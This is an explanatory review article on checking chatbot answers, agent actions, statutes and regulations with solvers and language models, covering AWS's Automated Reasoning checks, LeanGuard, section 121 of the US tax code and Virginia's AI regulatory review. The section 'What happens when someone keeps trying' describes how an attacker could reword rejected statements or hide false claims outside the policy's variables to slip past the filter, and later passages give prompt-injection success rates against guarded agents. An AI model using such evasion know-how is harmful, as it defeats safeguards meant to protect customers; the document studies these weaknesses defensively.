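An and colleagues chose the first measure because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often a request ends in a wrong approval. But the measure depends heavily on the mix of correct and wrong answers. Two thirds of the test answers were correct and couldn't produce a false acceptance. If every answer had been wrong, the same filter would have scored 98.2%. A filter that rejected everything would score 100%, so An and colleagues also report recall.

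Recall was 14.9%, so the service rejected about 85 of every 100 correct answers. Its overall accuracy was 42.4%, while rejecting every answer would have scored 33%. Each item appeared three times, so the runs weren't independent, and the 10 false acceptances could come from as few as four items.

An and colleagues ran other methods on the same items. In some, a language model read the document and judged the answer directly. SelfCheckGPT checks for disagreement between several answers from the same model. LINC, like the AWS service, translates text into logic for a theorem prover.

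| Method | Wrong answers accepted (of 558) | Correct answers accepted (of 1,131) | Soundness | Wrong share of acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS service, three translations agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| AWS service, two of three agree | 14 | 191 | 99.2% | 6.8% |
| AWS service, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Language-model judge, three votes agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 7.6% |
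| Language-model judge, extended reasoning | 49 | 622 | 97.1% | 7.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 976 | 93.0% | 10.8% |
| LINC | 1 | 75 | 99.9% | 1.3% |

Only the AWS service and LINC reached An and colleagues' target of 99% soundness, and LINC produced no verdict in 696 of the 1,689 cases. Using three redundant translations instead of one cut false acceptances from 27 to 10, but also eliminated nearly half of the correct acceptances.

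The service's lead looks smaller in the last column. When the judge with extended reasoning accepted an answer, it was wrong 7.3% of the time, not much more than the service's 5.6%, and it accepted almost four times as many correct answers. Much of the service's high soundness therefore comes from accepting so few answers. That may still be the right choice where a single wrong approval would do serious harm. The service also gives its customers a proof in terms of named rules that somebody can check, which the judge can't provide.

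These results are hard to reconcile with AWS's advertising. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". Read literally, that sounds like recall, which was 14.9% in this test, or accuracy, which was 42.4%. The only comparable figure above 99% is soundness. The announcement describes no test, so the claim may rest on other data, reviewed policies or a different version of the service, and "up to" could refer to the best of several cases. Even so, a buyer could easily expect the filter to recognise nearly all correct answers.

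### What happens when someone keeps trying

The proofs in the previous section cover every possible request, so an attacker gains nothing by trying more requests. Here the solver's proof covers only the formulas, and the translation from English to formulas is sometimes wrong, so an attacker who can submit unlimited statements needs only one translation error to succeed.

If each wrong statement had an independent 1.8% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 40 would pass would be 1 − 0.982⁴⁰, or about 52%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent. Submitting the same sentence 40 times would probably produce much the same verdict each time, which makes 52% too high for repeated submissions. But an attacker can reword a rejected statement using the service's explanation, which includes the rules involved and a scenario in which the statement fails. That could make 52% far too low.

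An and colleagues didn't test this, and they acknowledge that their mechanical alterations may not resemble the mistakes language models really make. The alterations resemble an attacker's work even less, because deleting a condition doesn't exploit any particular weakness in the translation, while an attacker would look for wording that all three models misread in the same way.

Another of their experiments gives a small hint. A language model revised rejected answers for up to ten rounds, using each method's feedback. Fourteen of the questions had no answer in the source document, so accepting any answer to them was a mistake. The AWS service eventually accepted one of the 14, a three-vote language-model judge accepted nine, and three other methods accepted all 14. The service did much better than the other methods, but one in 14 is about 7%, well above 1.8%, even though the revisions were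 aimed at a correct answer and not at fooling the checker. The sample is too small to conclude more.

AWS warns that the service doesn't protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read, and recommends a separate filter for that. The service also reports its findings without blocking anything, so the customer's own software must handle any result other than Valid. As the fake doctor's note showed, a Valid verdict covers only what the policy has variables for, so the easiest way past the filter may be to put the false part of a statement where no variable can represent it.

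### Deferral, revision and human vetting

An and colleagues respond to the low recall by arguing that a rejection is a deferral rather than a failure, because the chatbot can revise its answer using the service's feedback or pass the customer to a member of staff. They tested revision on policies from six businesses that people had already reviewed. The share of answers found Valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds.

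Most of the gain came from answers that were merely incomplete. Within five rounds, 69% of the answers that started as Satisfiable became Valid, as did 83% of those that started as Invalid, but only 25% of those with ambiguous translations. An and colleagues found that the better remedy for ambiguity was to fix the policy model, which often lacked a variable or had two that overlapped. The 46% is the service's own count, so it shows that the model learned to write answers the service accepts. Most of those answers are probably better, but nobody checked them independently in that experiment.

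Deferral is a bigger problem when the filter screens proposed rules. A chatbot can redraft an answer in seconds, while a rejected proposal usually goes to a human reviewer. At a recall of 14.9%, that reviewer would still have to read about 85 of every 100 acceptable proposals, so the filter would save very little time.

Careful human review of the policy model seems to help with both kinds of error. An and colleagues had the service translate Ryanair's refund policy, then spent several hours correcting the result. On 62 test items, recall rose from 25% to 45.5%, and false acceptances fell from two to none. (The paper reports a false-acceptance rate of 8.7% for the uncorrected version, but its counts give two out of 18, or 11.1%.) With only 18 wrong answers in the test, a filter that accepts 15% of wrong answers would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of rejecting them all. Only about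 a third of the tests were held out from the people making the corrections, so the improvement may also be somewhat overstated.

The corrections themselves show what the translation had got wrong. Early in the document, Ryanair states that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Much later it lists exceptions. The first policy model turned these into two flat rules:

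- If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, there is no refund.
- If the airline denied the passenger boarding, there is a refund.

The two rules can both be true, so a simple consistency check passes them. But together they imply that an airline never denies a passenger boarding and then flies without them, which is what usually happens when a passenger is denied boarding. When a test question described that situation, the service returned Impossible and listed the two rules. Someone then had to add the exception to the first rule.

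Other problems were in the English policy itself. It offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who waits and flies anyway can claim it. It also leaves open what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it. Better translation wouldn't answer these questions, so somebody at the airline has to decide.

### When the translators agree and are wrong

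Redundant translation catches a mistake only if the models don't all make it. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), written partly by members of the same AWS team, shows why the solver can't be relied on to reveal the mistake either. It studies wrong translations that give the same verdict as the right one. For example, if a model translated the constraint from the treasurer's firm as "payments *under* 10,000 need two signatures", the formula would still be satisfiable, just like the correct one, so the solver's answer alone wouldn't show the error.

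Singh and colleagues collected 950 translations that language models had produced for 197 problems. Of these, 260 were wrong in this way. They then scored methods for detecting the wrong translations by the chance of ranking a correct translation above a wrong one. The solver's verdict alone scores exactly 0.5, the same as a coin flip, because the verdicts are identical by construction. Translating back into English and comparing scored only 0.578 on a smaller set. Looking for agreement among five samples scored 0.863.

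Their own method scored 0.961. They trained a language model on thousands of translations, each labelled by a solver that had compared it with a reference formula in both directions. The trained model needs only the English and the candidate formula, and its confidence that they match serves as the score. This could be a useful second check on a system like AWS's, but it's statistical, and the model learned to match reference formulas that are themselves somebody's reading of the text. Singh and colleagues also asked a panel of language models what the English meant in a set of disputed cases. The trained model agreed with the panel less well than an ordinary language-model judge did (0.679 against 0.778).

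In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty with the benchmarks that researchers use to score translation into temporal logic, which expresses the order of events. They found reference formulas that were wrong, others that were always true or always false, and one collection in which 76% of the test items also appeared in the training material. They also removed 60 items whose wording allowed two readings. For example, "first go to A, then to B" could be read as forbidding an earlier visit to B. The reference formulas consistently assumed that it doesn't, so a model that read "first" more strictly was marked wrong. On one collection, ordinary prompting scored 76.5% with the ambiguous items and 97.4% without them, so most of the apparent translation errors there were disagreements about what the English meant.

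Real laws are much harder to translate into formulas than benchmark instructions. Saha and colleagues had two language models, each at two settings, translate instructions for robots, averaging nine words, and 108 sections of Virginia's driving law, averaging 273 words. All four translations were equivalent for 86.7% of the instructions but only 25% of the legal sections. A filter that required unanimous agreement, as the AWS service does by default, would have set aside three quarters of the legal sections.

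When two formulas differ, their system, NeuroSTAR, computes a short sequence of events that one allows and the other forbids. A language model then judges which formula is right about that sequence, according to the English text. Deciding whether one particular driver broke the law is easier than writing the whole law as a formula. The translators revise their formulas based on these judgements, and the process converged on a formula for 107 of the 108 sections.

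However, convergence didn't prove that a formula was correct. One of the formulas was trivially true. For each of the other 106, human raters looked at one sequence of events that the formula forbids, and for 89 formulas a majority was sure that the law forbids it too. The other 17 had converged but still failed this easy test. Passing it doesn't show that a formula is correct either, since the test checks only one example.

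The clearest example of shared mistakes comes from a study of computer code. In *FCP*, Shashank (2026) gave three language models ten programming requests, each with a hidden conflict. One described an online shop with free shipping from $50 and a rule that adding items must never lower the bill. These conflict because raising a basket from $49.99 to $50 cuts the bill from $54.98, including shipping, to $50. In nine of the ten tasks, all three models resolved the conflict the same way. Their programs violated the requests in 33 places but passed every test the models had written for them.

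Shashank's own checker has two models formalize each requirement without seeing the code or each other's work. It certified only three of the 33 violations. All three came from one task, in which both formalizers and all three programmers had read an ambiguous phrase the same way. Adding another reading of that phrase removed the error, but no one could have known from the agreement alone that another reading was needed.

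A model meant only to translate a problem can also end up doing the solver's job. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) reports that models asked to write a formal problem often work out the solution first. A few then build their answer into the formula, including any mistakes, and the solver confirms it. The best remedy was to hide the actual values behind placeholders until the program runs. In the park example, the model would translate the visitor's question without being told that she has $35.40.

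### Doing without the solver, or without the second translation

Some designers have given up on formal proof. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) argue that the logic that solvers accept is too restrictive for many real policies. One of their examples is a support desk that must escalate a conversation once the customer has raised the same unresolved problem three times. To check this, a program has to decide which messages repeat the problem and count them. In SCOPE, a strong language model writes such a program in Python. The program sends narrow questions to a small, cheap model ("does this message repeat the earlier complaint?") and does the counting itself. Other models look for cases where the program departs from the written policy, and these cases guide the next revision.

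With the weakest of the small models tested, SCOPE's accuracy ranged from 78% to 87% on four tasks, well above the same model's accuracy with a simple prompt. Its verdicts were also steadier. With two open models running the programs, only 5% to 7% of the items on one task changed verdict over five runs, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 working directly from the policy. But steady verdicts can still be wrong, and a filter with these accuracy figures gets roughly one case in six wrong. Mazza and Levi, who work for a company in this business, acknowledge that the programs are only as good as the strong model's reading of the policy and that nobody yet knows how to verify them.

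*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) still uses proof but removes one of the two translations. It checks the actions of AI agents, such as issuing a refund, against policies written in Lean, the proof-checking language that Cedar's designers also used. A language model helps draft each policy from English, people correct the draft by hand, and the policy then stays fixed. The agent's proposed actions are already structured commands, with a named tool and named inputs, so no language model has to translate them when the check runs. An attacker therefore has no wording to exploit at that point.

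Sankar and colleagues proved that the check allows an action only if the Lean policy permits it. In a test with five models acting as customer-service agents, unguarded agents carried out at least 33 actions that the policy forbids, and guarded agents carried out none. The proof made that zero almost certain in advance, so a separate evaluation better indicates what problems remain. A language-model judge working from the original English policy flagged 6.5% of the guarded conversations, compared with 9.7% of the unguarded ones. An audit found that some of these flags were the judge's mistakes, while others involved requirements that nobody had put into the Lean policy. Sankar and colleagues note that the proofs don't catch errors or omissions in drafting the Lean policy.

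Here too, strict rules hindered legitimate work. In a second test, which included deliberate attacks, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the policy in that test let agents read records and change almost nothing, and the share of legitimate tasks they completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The guard also checks only actions, not what the agent writes to the customer. When the harm was in the text of the reply, attacks on guarded customer-service and travel agents still succeeded 30.2% of the time.

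## Section 121 of the US tax code: finding a contradiction in a statute

Ryanair could settle the gaps in its refund policy by rewriting it, but people applying a statute have to follow its wording until a legislature changes it. In *Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages*, the tax-law professor Lawsky (2026) used a solver to help show that section 121 of the US tax code produces two different results for some married couples on the same facts.

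Lawsky tests the fixed constraints themselves rather than a proposed rule. Any rulebook needs this check before a filter can rely on it.

### The exclusion for home sales

People who sell a home at a profit can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their taxable income. To qualify, they must have owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the five years before the sale, and they can't have used the exclusion for another home in the two years before the sale.

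A married couple filing a joint return can exclude up to $500,000 if at least one spouse meets the ownership test, both meet the residence test, and neither has used the exclusion in the last two years. If they don't meet these conditions, their limit is the sum of what each could exclude if they weren't married. In calculating that sum, each spouse counts as an owner for as long as either of them owned the home.

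Congress also gave a partial exclusion to people who have to sell early because of a new job, their health or unforeseen circumstances. Their limit is proportional to the time they qualified. A single woman who sells after 12 months because her job has moved can exclude up to 12/24 of $250,000, or $125,000.

The trouble lies in the words that identify which limit to reduce. In the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 121* (2011), it is "the dollar limitation under paragraph (1) or (2) of subsection (b), whichever is applicable". Paragraph (1) contains the $250,000 limit for one person. Paragraph (2) contains both the $500,000 limit for couples and the sum for couples who fall short. If a couple fall short and sell early for a good reason, there are two ways to work out their limit:

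- The separate calculation reduces each spouse's $250,000 according to that spouse's own time, then adds the results.
- The joint calculation reduces the couple's $500,000 once.

### One couple, two answers

The standard example comes from a Treasury regulation in the Federal Register (2002). A husband has owned and lived in a house since 1996. He marries on January 15, 1999, and his wife moves in. On January 15, 2000, he sells the house because her job has moved. Neither of them has used the exclusion in the last two years.

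Under the separate calculation, the husband qualifies for his full $250,000. The wife has lived there for 365 of the required 730 days, so her share is 365/730 × $250,000, or $125,000. Together they can exclude $375,000.

The joint calculation needs a single period for the couple, and Congress didn't specify how to get one from two people's histories. Using the wife's shorter period gives half of $500,000, or $250,000. Using the husband's longer period gives the whole $500,000. Averaging his two years (the most that can count) with her one gives 18 months, and therefore $375,000. On a gain of $400,000, they would owe tax on $25,000 under the separate calculation. Under the joint calculation, they would owe tax on $150,000 using her period, nothing using his, or $25,000 using the average.

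A little algebra shows how general the problem is. Let *h* and *w* be the number of months for which each spouse qualifies, up to 24, and let *c* be the couple's combined period. The two limits are:

- Separate: 250,000 × (*h* + *w*) / 24
- Joint: 500,000 × *c* / 24

If *c* is the average of *h* and *w*, the two formulas are identical. If *c* is the shorter period, the joint calculation gives about $10,417 less for every month of difference between the spouses' periods. If *c* is the longer period, it gives more by the same amount. Unless *c* is the average, the two calculations agree only for couples whose periods match.

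Treasury chose the separate calculation. Its regulation sets the limit for couples who fall short at the sum of their separate limits. In its worked example, the limit for the husband and wife is $375,000. The regulation took effect in December 2002, more than five years after Congress rewrote the exclusion. But its general formula for early sales still multiplies $250,000, or $500,000 "for certain joint filers", by a fraction, and doesn't specify whose time goes into the fraction for a couple, so someone who formalized that sentence alone would face the same choice.

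### Searching for facts on which the readings differ

Lawsky writes both calculations as code and has Z3, one of the solvers inside Zelkova, look for facts on which they give different limits. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) describes her program, which encodes the time tests and dollar limits and leaves the periods of ownership and residence, any earlier exclusions and the size of the gain as unknowns. If any values produce two different limits, the readings are not equivalent.

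The statute doesn't specify whether to count in days, months or years, so Lawsky runs the search for each unit with each way of combining the spouses' periods (shorter, longer or average). As in the algebra, the readings differ under the shorter-period and longer-period rules and agree under the average. Treasury's regulation later removed both uncertainties for couples like the one above. It lets taxpayers count in days or months, and it treats the spouses separately, so no combined period is needed.

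A solver's counterexample isn't necessarily striking. When the search counted in days and used the longer period, it found a couple whose limit was $251,027 under one reading and $251,370 under the other, a difference of $343. One spouse qualified for 366 days and the other for 367. This is enough to prove that the readings differ, but a legislator might well dismiss it as a rounding problem. The Treasury example of a husband and wife, which was chosen by people, makes the stakes much clearer.

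Checking only whether section 121 is satisfiable would have missed the problem, because couples in which both spouses meet the two-year tests get $500,000 on either reading. The conflict appears only when someone adds facts that trigger it, as with AWS's rules about vacation days.

Whether this is a contradiction depends on how one reads the law. If both calculations bind the couple, the statute sets two different limits for them, which is a contradiction in the strict sense. If "whichever is applicable" has one correct meaning that nobody can identify for certain, the statute is only ambiguous. Lawsky takes the stronger view that it mandates inconsistent outcomes, while Yadamsuren and colleagues use both descriptions. The reading chosen affects what a filter can detect. If the translator encodes both calculations as binding rules, the solver will report a conflict when it checks this couple's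 case. If the translator encodes only one reading, the formulas will be consistent, and people who rely on them won't learn that another reading was possible.

### Can a language model find the conflict?

Yadamsuren and colleagues, who work at Loyola University Chicago, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now old, on the conflict that Lawsky had found. They gave it the text of section 121 and three prompts, each more specific than the last:

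- Asked to find any inconsistencies, it missed this one.
- Told that two rules seemed to apply to the same situation with different outcomes, it picked the wrong pair of rules.
- Told that "whichever is applicable" seemed to be inconsistent, it explained the problem correctly.

They then repeated the test with a version of the statute in Prolog, a programming language for deriving what follows from a list of facts and rules. GPT-4o had written this version itself, with several rounds of debugging. Again only the third prompt succeeded, and this time the model's explanation left out the provision about adding the spouses' separate limits, which is half of the conflict.

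One success in three is a rough measure, because Yadamsuren and colleagues ran each prompt once and a single person scored the answers. The scoring may also have been harsh. GPT-4o, given the broadest prompt and the Prolog rules, reported that the relief for early sales might clash with the formula for couples who fall short. This answer scored zero, although it is close to how Marks (2026), in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, describes Lawsky's conflict. Still, the only clear successes came after the prompt quoted the faulty phrase.

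In the second half of the study, the Prolog program detected the inconsistencies. For the Treasury example, it computed $375,000 under the separate calculation and $250,000 under the joint one, and reported the mismatch. Elsewhere, Yadamsuren and colleagues give the joint figure as $500,000. Both joint figures are possible, since $250,000 uses the shorter period and $500,000 the longer. The program also searched for new cases and found a couple who had met every test except that one spouse had used the exclusion 23 months earlier. The couple's limit was $489,583 under the separate calculation and $479,167 under the joint one. The program gave the same results every time, and Yadamsuren and colleagues conclude that it can identify inconsistencies "autonomously".

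That claim is too strong. The first version of the program contained only the separate calculation, so it had no second result to compare and couldn't have detected a conflict. The joint calculation was added after GPT-5, a newer model, compared the program with Lawsky's published code and found that it was missing. By then Lawsky had already done the hard part, noticing that the phrase could mean two things. The program automated the search for couples to whom the difference mattered.

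For the same reason, comparing the program's perfect score with GPT-4o's one in three is misleading. GPT-4o had to find a conflict in a page of legal English, while the program had to detect that two formulas gave different numbers. The program's later agreement with Lawsky's Z3 results isn't independent confirmation either, because it had been corrected using her code as a model.

The comparison with Lawsky's code also revealed three ordinary translation errors:

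- The program reduced the limit according to time lived in the home, and ignored the time since the last exclusion and the length of ownership.
- It cut the exclusion of people who qualified in full, if they also had a good reason for selling.
- It let one spouse's history satisfy the tests for both.

The program had run without complaint in spite of all three, and GPT-5 found them with a correct version to compare against.

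A fairer test of automatic detection would be to have several models formalize the statute separately and use a solver to compare the results, as AWS does with chatbot answers. That would expose this conflict only if the formalizations used different calculations, and Shashank's experiment suggests that they often wouldn't. Newer models might do better, but section 121 is no longer a good test for them because their training data may have included discussion of the conflict.

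### Contradictions in the facts of a case

GPT-4o's reliance on a pointed question may not be limited to that older model. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) found something similar in six newer models, though they planted contradictions in the facts of tax cases rather than in the law. They started with 91 cases from a standard benchmark, each asking how much tax someone owes. From these they made 78 versions with a necessary number removed and 108 with an added sentence that contradicted a stated fact.

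In one case, Alice earned $39,212, files separately from her husband Bob, and owes $6,621 in tax. The altered version adds a contradictory statement that they file jointly. GPT-5 mini answered $6,621 for both versions, although its instructions allowed it to return no answer if the facts didn't determine one. When Sadowski and Chudziak asked the same model to check the altered facts instead of calculating the tax, it reported the conflict.

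| Model | Correct on unaltered cases | Gave no answer to contradictory cases | Gave the original answer to contradictory cases | Reported the contradiction when asked to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 1.2% | 74.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 14.8% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 4.6% | 76.2% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 7.4% | 22.5% | 68.5% |
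| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 43.2% | 7.4% | 77.2% |

An answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the right amount. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did badly even on unaltered cases, perhaps because they had to reply with a single number and, unlike the other four models, didn't reason step by step first. The main finding is therefore based on the four accurate models, which still calculated an answer for most contradictions without indicating that anything was wrong.

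Sadowski and Chudziak contrast this with missing facts, where the models reproduced the original answer at most 1.3% of the time. That difference is partly unavoidable, since a model can hardly reproduce the right tax without knowing the income. Comparing how often the models declined to answer is fairer. The four accurate models declined in 27% to 92% of the cases with a missing number, but in at most 15% of the contradictory ones. The models didn't handle missing numbers safely either, and Qwen3.7-Plus often answered $0 in those cases.

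The remedy is a second call to the same model for each case, which checks whether the facts are sufficient and consistent. If the check finds a contradiction, the system withholds its answer. With this step, the six systems withheld between 70.7% and 83.0% of their answers to contradictory cases. The check also lowered accuracy on unaltered cases by 0 to 5.1 percentage points, because it sometimes flagged contradictions that weren't there. Running the calculation three times and looking for disagreement caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions for the accurate models.

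The second call works only because the system ignores most of the other problems the model flags. The models could also flag a missing fact, and they did so for about 80% of the unaltered cases, often because the text didn't mention something like the taxpayer's age. A system that acted on every flag would have blocked all of these good cases.

Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a model has to stop when a number is missing but can still calculate when two facts conflict. The wording of the task may also matter. The checking instructions listed contradictions as a possible verdict, while the calculation instructions mentioned only facts that don't determine an answer. Like GPT-4o with "whichever is applicable", the models did better when told what kind of problem to look for.

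The four accurate models caught 95% to 97% of conflicts about joint and separate filing, but only 30% to 59% of those where a couple with a child had "no dependents". The models may have been right not to flag some of the missed dependent cases, because a child counts as a dependent only if they meet tests of age, residence and support. A solver would catch a strict contradiction every time, as long as whoever translated the case for it kept both facts.

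### Choosing a reading

Lawyers routinely use conventions to resolve apparent contradictions in statutes. For instance, a specific rule overrides a general one, and a later law overrides an earlier one. Marks gives the example of one provision that requires a payment of $10 and another that requires $20. A solver that took both as exact amounts would report a contradiction, but a lawyer would read the first as "at least $10" and have the taxpayer pay $20. A formalization that leaves out these conventions will produce false alarms.

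The conventions don't resolve the conflict in section 121, because Congress passed the competing provisions together and neither is more specific than the other. Z3 can prove that the separate and joint calculations give different results, but it can't show which one Congress meant, because the proof would be the same either way. Treasury had the authority to choose, and its choice is hard to challenge in court because it usually favours the taxpayer.

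Lawsky is concerned with conflicts that no official has resolved yet. Tax software has to return a result, so its programmer ends up choosing a reading without the authority to do so. She argues that Congress, the courts and the agencies should resolve such conflicts, and that programming languages for law should make unresolved ones hard to encode.

Her example of such a language is Catala, which lets lawyers and programmers write code alongside the text of a statute. According to COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, it has mainly been used for French tax law so far. A Catala program states general rules and the exceptions that override them, much as statutes do. If two rules could clash, the author has to state which takes priority while writing the program. Z3 instead takes the formulas it is given and searches for facts on which they disagree.

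This helps with section 121 because the author can't quietly include both calculations. But the author can still pick the wrong one, and the program will run. *CUTECat* (2024), a paper on a testing tool for Catala, warns that Catala programs can contain mistaken interpretations, as well as contradictory exceptions and gaps inherited from the law itself. Stating a priority helps only if somebody with authority chose it, or if the program flags the choice as unresolved, which is how Lawsky wants to use Catala.

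The best time to find such conflicts is before a bill becomes law. *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations* (Lawsky, 2024) gives an example from 2017, when Congress created a tax credit for 2018 to 2025. A chain of cross-references meant that a claim could depend on a person earning less than the "exemption amount", which the same legislation set at $0 for those years. Under the law as written, nobody could have claimed the credit, and the IRS, the federal tax agency, had to fix the problem. A check for rules that can never apply would have caught this even if nobody had suspected a fault or supplied a second reading.

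The same tools would help people who want to avoid tax. Someone with a formal version of the code could have a computer search it for combinations of rules that reduce their tax in ways Congress never intended. Lawsky expects this to make tax shelters much easier to find, and suggests that Congress run such searches on its own drafts first.

For a conflict like the one in section 121, a search at that stage could give the drafters a specific example to discuss, such as a husband with two qualifying years and a wife with one. The committee could then decide how much the couple should be able to exclude and write the answer into the bill.

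## Virginia's review of regulations: a language model compares rules with statutes

Legislatures leave much of the detail of law to agencies, which write regulations. A regulation has to stay within the statute that authorises it, but agencies don't always update their regulations when legislatures amend or repeal statutes. In 2025 Virginia hired a start-up to compare the state's regulations with its statutes using language models. Here the statutes are the fixed constraints, and the regulations are checked as proposed rules would be, although they are already in force. Neither the state nor the company mentions a solver in describing the system, so the case shows what happens when a language model judges consistency alone.

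### The order and the pilot

Glenn Youngkin became governor of Virginia in 2022. He told state agencies to cut their regulatory requirements by 25% and created a small Office of Regulatory Management to run the effort. A requirement is anything that a regulation obliges or forbids someone to do. On 11 July 2025 he signed Executive Order 51, which added an AI tool to the effort. The tool would scan every regulation and guidance document, flag regulations that contradict their statutes, identify redundancies and suggest shorter wording, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025). The order also required agencies to respond to the findings and to use AI in their periodic reviews from 2026, according to Reason's *Virginia Is Using AI To Identify Illegal and Redundant Regulations*.

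By then the pilot was more than two months old. Vulcan Technologies, a company founded within the past year, had a three-month contract worth $150,000. Its co-founder Tanner Jones told the news site Route Fifty that the company had bid a tenth of what the consulting firm Deloitte bid.

Most of what is public about the tool comes from Jones and from Reeve Bull, who directed the office. Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia's AI-driven streamlining of regulations* and VPM News' *Youngkin turns to AI firm in quest to cut 35% of state regulations* describe roughly this process:

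1. The system gathers statutes, regulations and court decisions into one database and divides the text into single provisions. A separate program watches for changes in the law.
2. AI agents link each regulation to the law behind it and look for overlaps.
3. The agents judge whether the statute itself dictates a requirement or leaves the matter to the agency.
4. The system flags mismatches and drafts possible changes, and agency staff decide what to do about them.

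In *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform*, Bull explains why the third step matters. If the statute dictates a requirement, only the legislature can remove it. If the statute leaves the agency a choice, the agency may relax the rule. If the requirement has no support in the statute, the agency has to change it.

To illustrate a mismatch, Jones described an agency that charges a $300 fine under a provision the legislature has since repealed, while the statute sets the fine at $200. Bull's illustration was a $200 fee where the statute allows only $100. Neither man claimed that the tool had found such a case in Virginia.

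### What the 35% figure measures

By the end of Youngkin's administration in January 2026, agencies had "streamlined" 119,784 of 335,511 requirements, or 35.70%, according to the Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026). The AI pilot, which is often mentioned beside this figure, can't explain most of it. The state had already announced a 26.8% reduction in *Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces Achieving 25% Reduction Target for Regulatory Requirements* (2025), three days before Youngkin signed the AI order, and the office was still preparing its report on the tool's findings. The tool might have contributed to the remaining 8.9 percentage points, or about 30,000 requirements, but agencies were also making cuts without it during those months, and the office doesn't separate the two.

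Two agencies account for 77% of the total, and much of their reduction predates the pilot. The housing department contributed 48,237 requirements, largely through a calculation about building costs. Changes such as looser limits on stair heights took $24,102 off the cost of a new house. In September 2024, the department divided this by the $93,870 that regulation is thought to add and claimed a 25.7% reduction in stringency. The transport department contributed 43,773, and VPM News reports that one change to its rules on highway access had accounted for 21,684 by July 2025.

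The figure also counts requirements that were eased rather than repealed. When the state cut the required training for cosmetologists from 1,500 hours to 1,000, the board responsible got credit for a third of each requirement involved. Cary Coglianese, who directs the University of Pennsylvania's programme on regulation, told VPM News that headline counts can exaggerate the effect of deregulation, since many of the deleted pages may be ones nobody reads.

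The tool's effect is slightly easier to see in guidance documents, which explain regulations. Agencies had cut 47.9% of the words by the date of the order and 49.69% by the end. The office attributes almost all of the reduction to deleting whole documents. The tool had recommended shortening most of the remaining documents by 10% to 50%, but agencies had only begun to act on this, and many told the office they lacked the time.

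The office calls the pilot "highly successful", but its account doesn't state how many flags the tool raised, how many of them officials upheld or how many rules changed as a result. It also gives no error rate, and neither does Bull's later essay or the office's web page on AI, which mostly links to press coverage. An outsider therefore can't tell how often the tool was right.

Abigail Spanberger succeeded Youngkin in January 2026 and signed an order ending the programme on 30 June. *Development and Review of State Agency Regulations* (2026) rescinds Executive Order 51, the reduction target and all guidance on the AI pilot, and refers to the "former" Office of Regulatory Management. Agencies must still review each regulation every four years and consider whether it conflicts with state or federal law, and the Attorney General checks that the regulation has statutory authority. The order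 gives no reason for dropping the AI review, so it isn't evidence that the tool performed badly, and it doesn't forbid agencies to use AI for the same work. No later order in the governor's list of *Executive Actions* has a title that suggests a replacement.

### What a flag can establish

Jones's example is easy to write as formulas. Let *f* be the fine that the agency charges. The regulation becomes *f* = 300, and the formula for the statute depends on its wording:

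- "A fine of $200" becomes *f* = 200, and the regulation contradicts it.
- "A fine of up to $200" becomes *f* ≤ 200, and the regulation contradicts this too.
- "A fine of at least $200" becomes *f* ≥ 200, and the regulation complies.

A solver would prove each of these verdicts from the formulas. A language model that reads the two passages would probably reach the same verdicts, because the case is simple. But its answers would come without proof and might change with a different prompt.

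An official can check a flag by reading the two passages it points to and seeing whether the amounts differ. The flag therefore does much the same job as a solver's counterexample, however the model arrived at it. When the model raises no flag, the official has nothing to check. Unlike a solver that finds no counterexample, the model may have missed a mismatch, as the tax models did when they kept calculating despite contradictory facts.

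A flag can also be wrong even when the two passages differ. Suppose the legislature raised the fine to $300 in the state budget, but the agency never cited the budget provision. If the tool reads only the cited statute, it will flag a lawful fine. Virginia's Office of Regulatory Management identifies this as a general weakness, because regulations often omit some of the statutes behind them, particularly provisions in the Budget Act, and almost never cite federal law. The alternative is to search all of Virginia and federal law for each rule, which the office calls very slow and "prone to producing false positives". A solver given the same incomplete citations would make the same mistake.

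### Contradictions in ten privacy policies

There are no error rates from Virginia, so the nearest evidence comes from a study of privacy policies. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to list pairs of contradictory statements in the policies of ten popular apps, about 52,600 words in total. Both were leading models when the study began in January 2026. The researchers tested each model with a short prompt and, separately, with a detailed one that defined a contradiction, making four configurations. Two of them then checked the reported pairs by hand and counted borderline cases as false alarms.

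Only 18 of the 120 reported contradictions (15%) were real. Both models were more accurate with the detailed prompt, which included the definition. The share of GPT-5.2's flags that were right rose from 9.1% (4 of 44) with the short prompt to 26.3% (5 of 19) with the detailed one, and Gemini's rose from 17.1% to 25.0%. One false alarm came from WhatsApp's policy, which names an Irish company as the provider for European users and tells people to send privacy questions to an American one. With the short prompt, a model treated the two names as a conflict.

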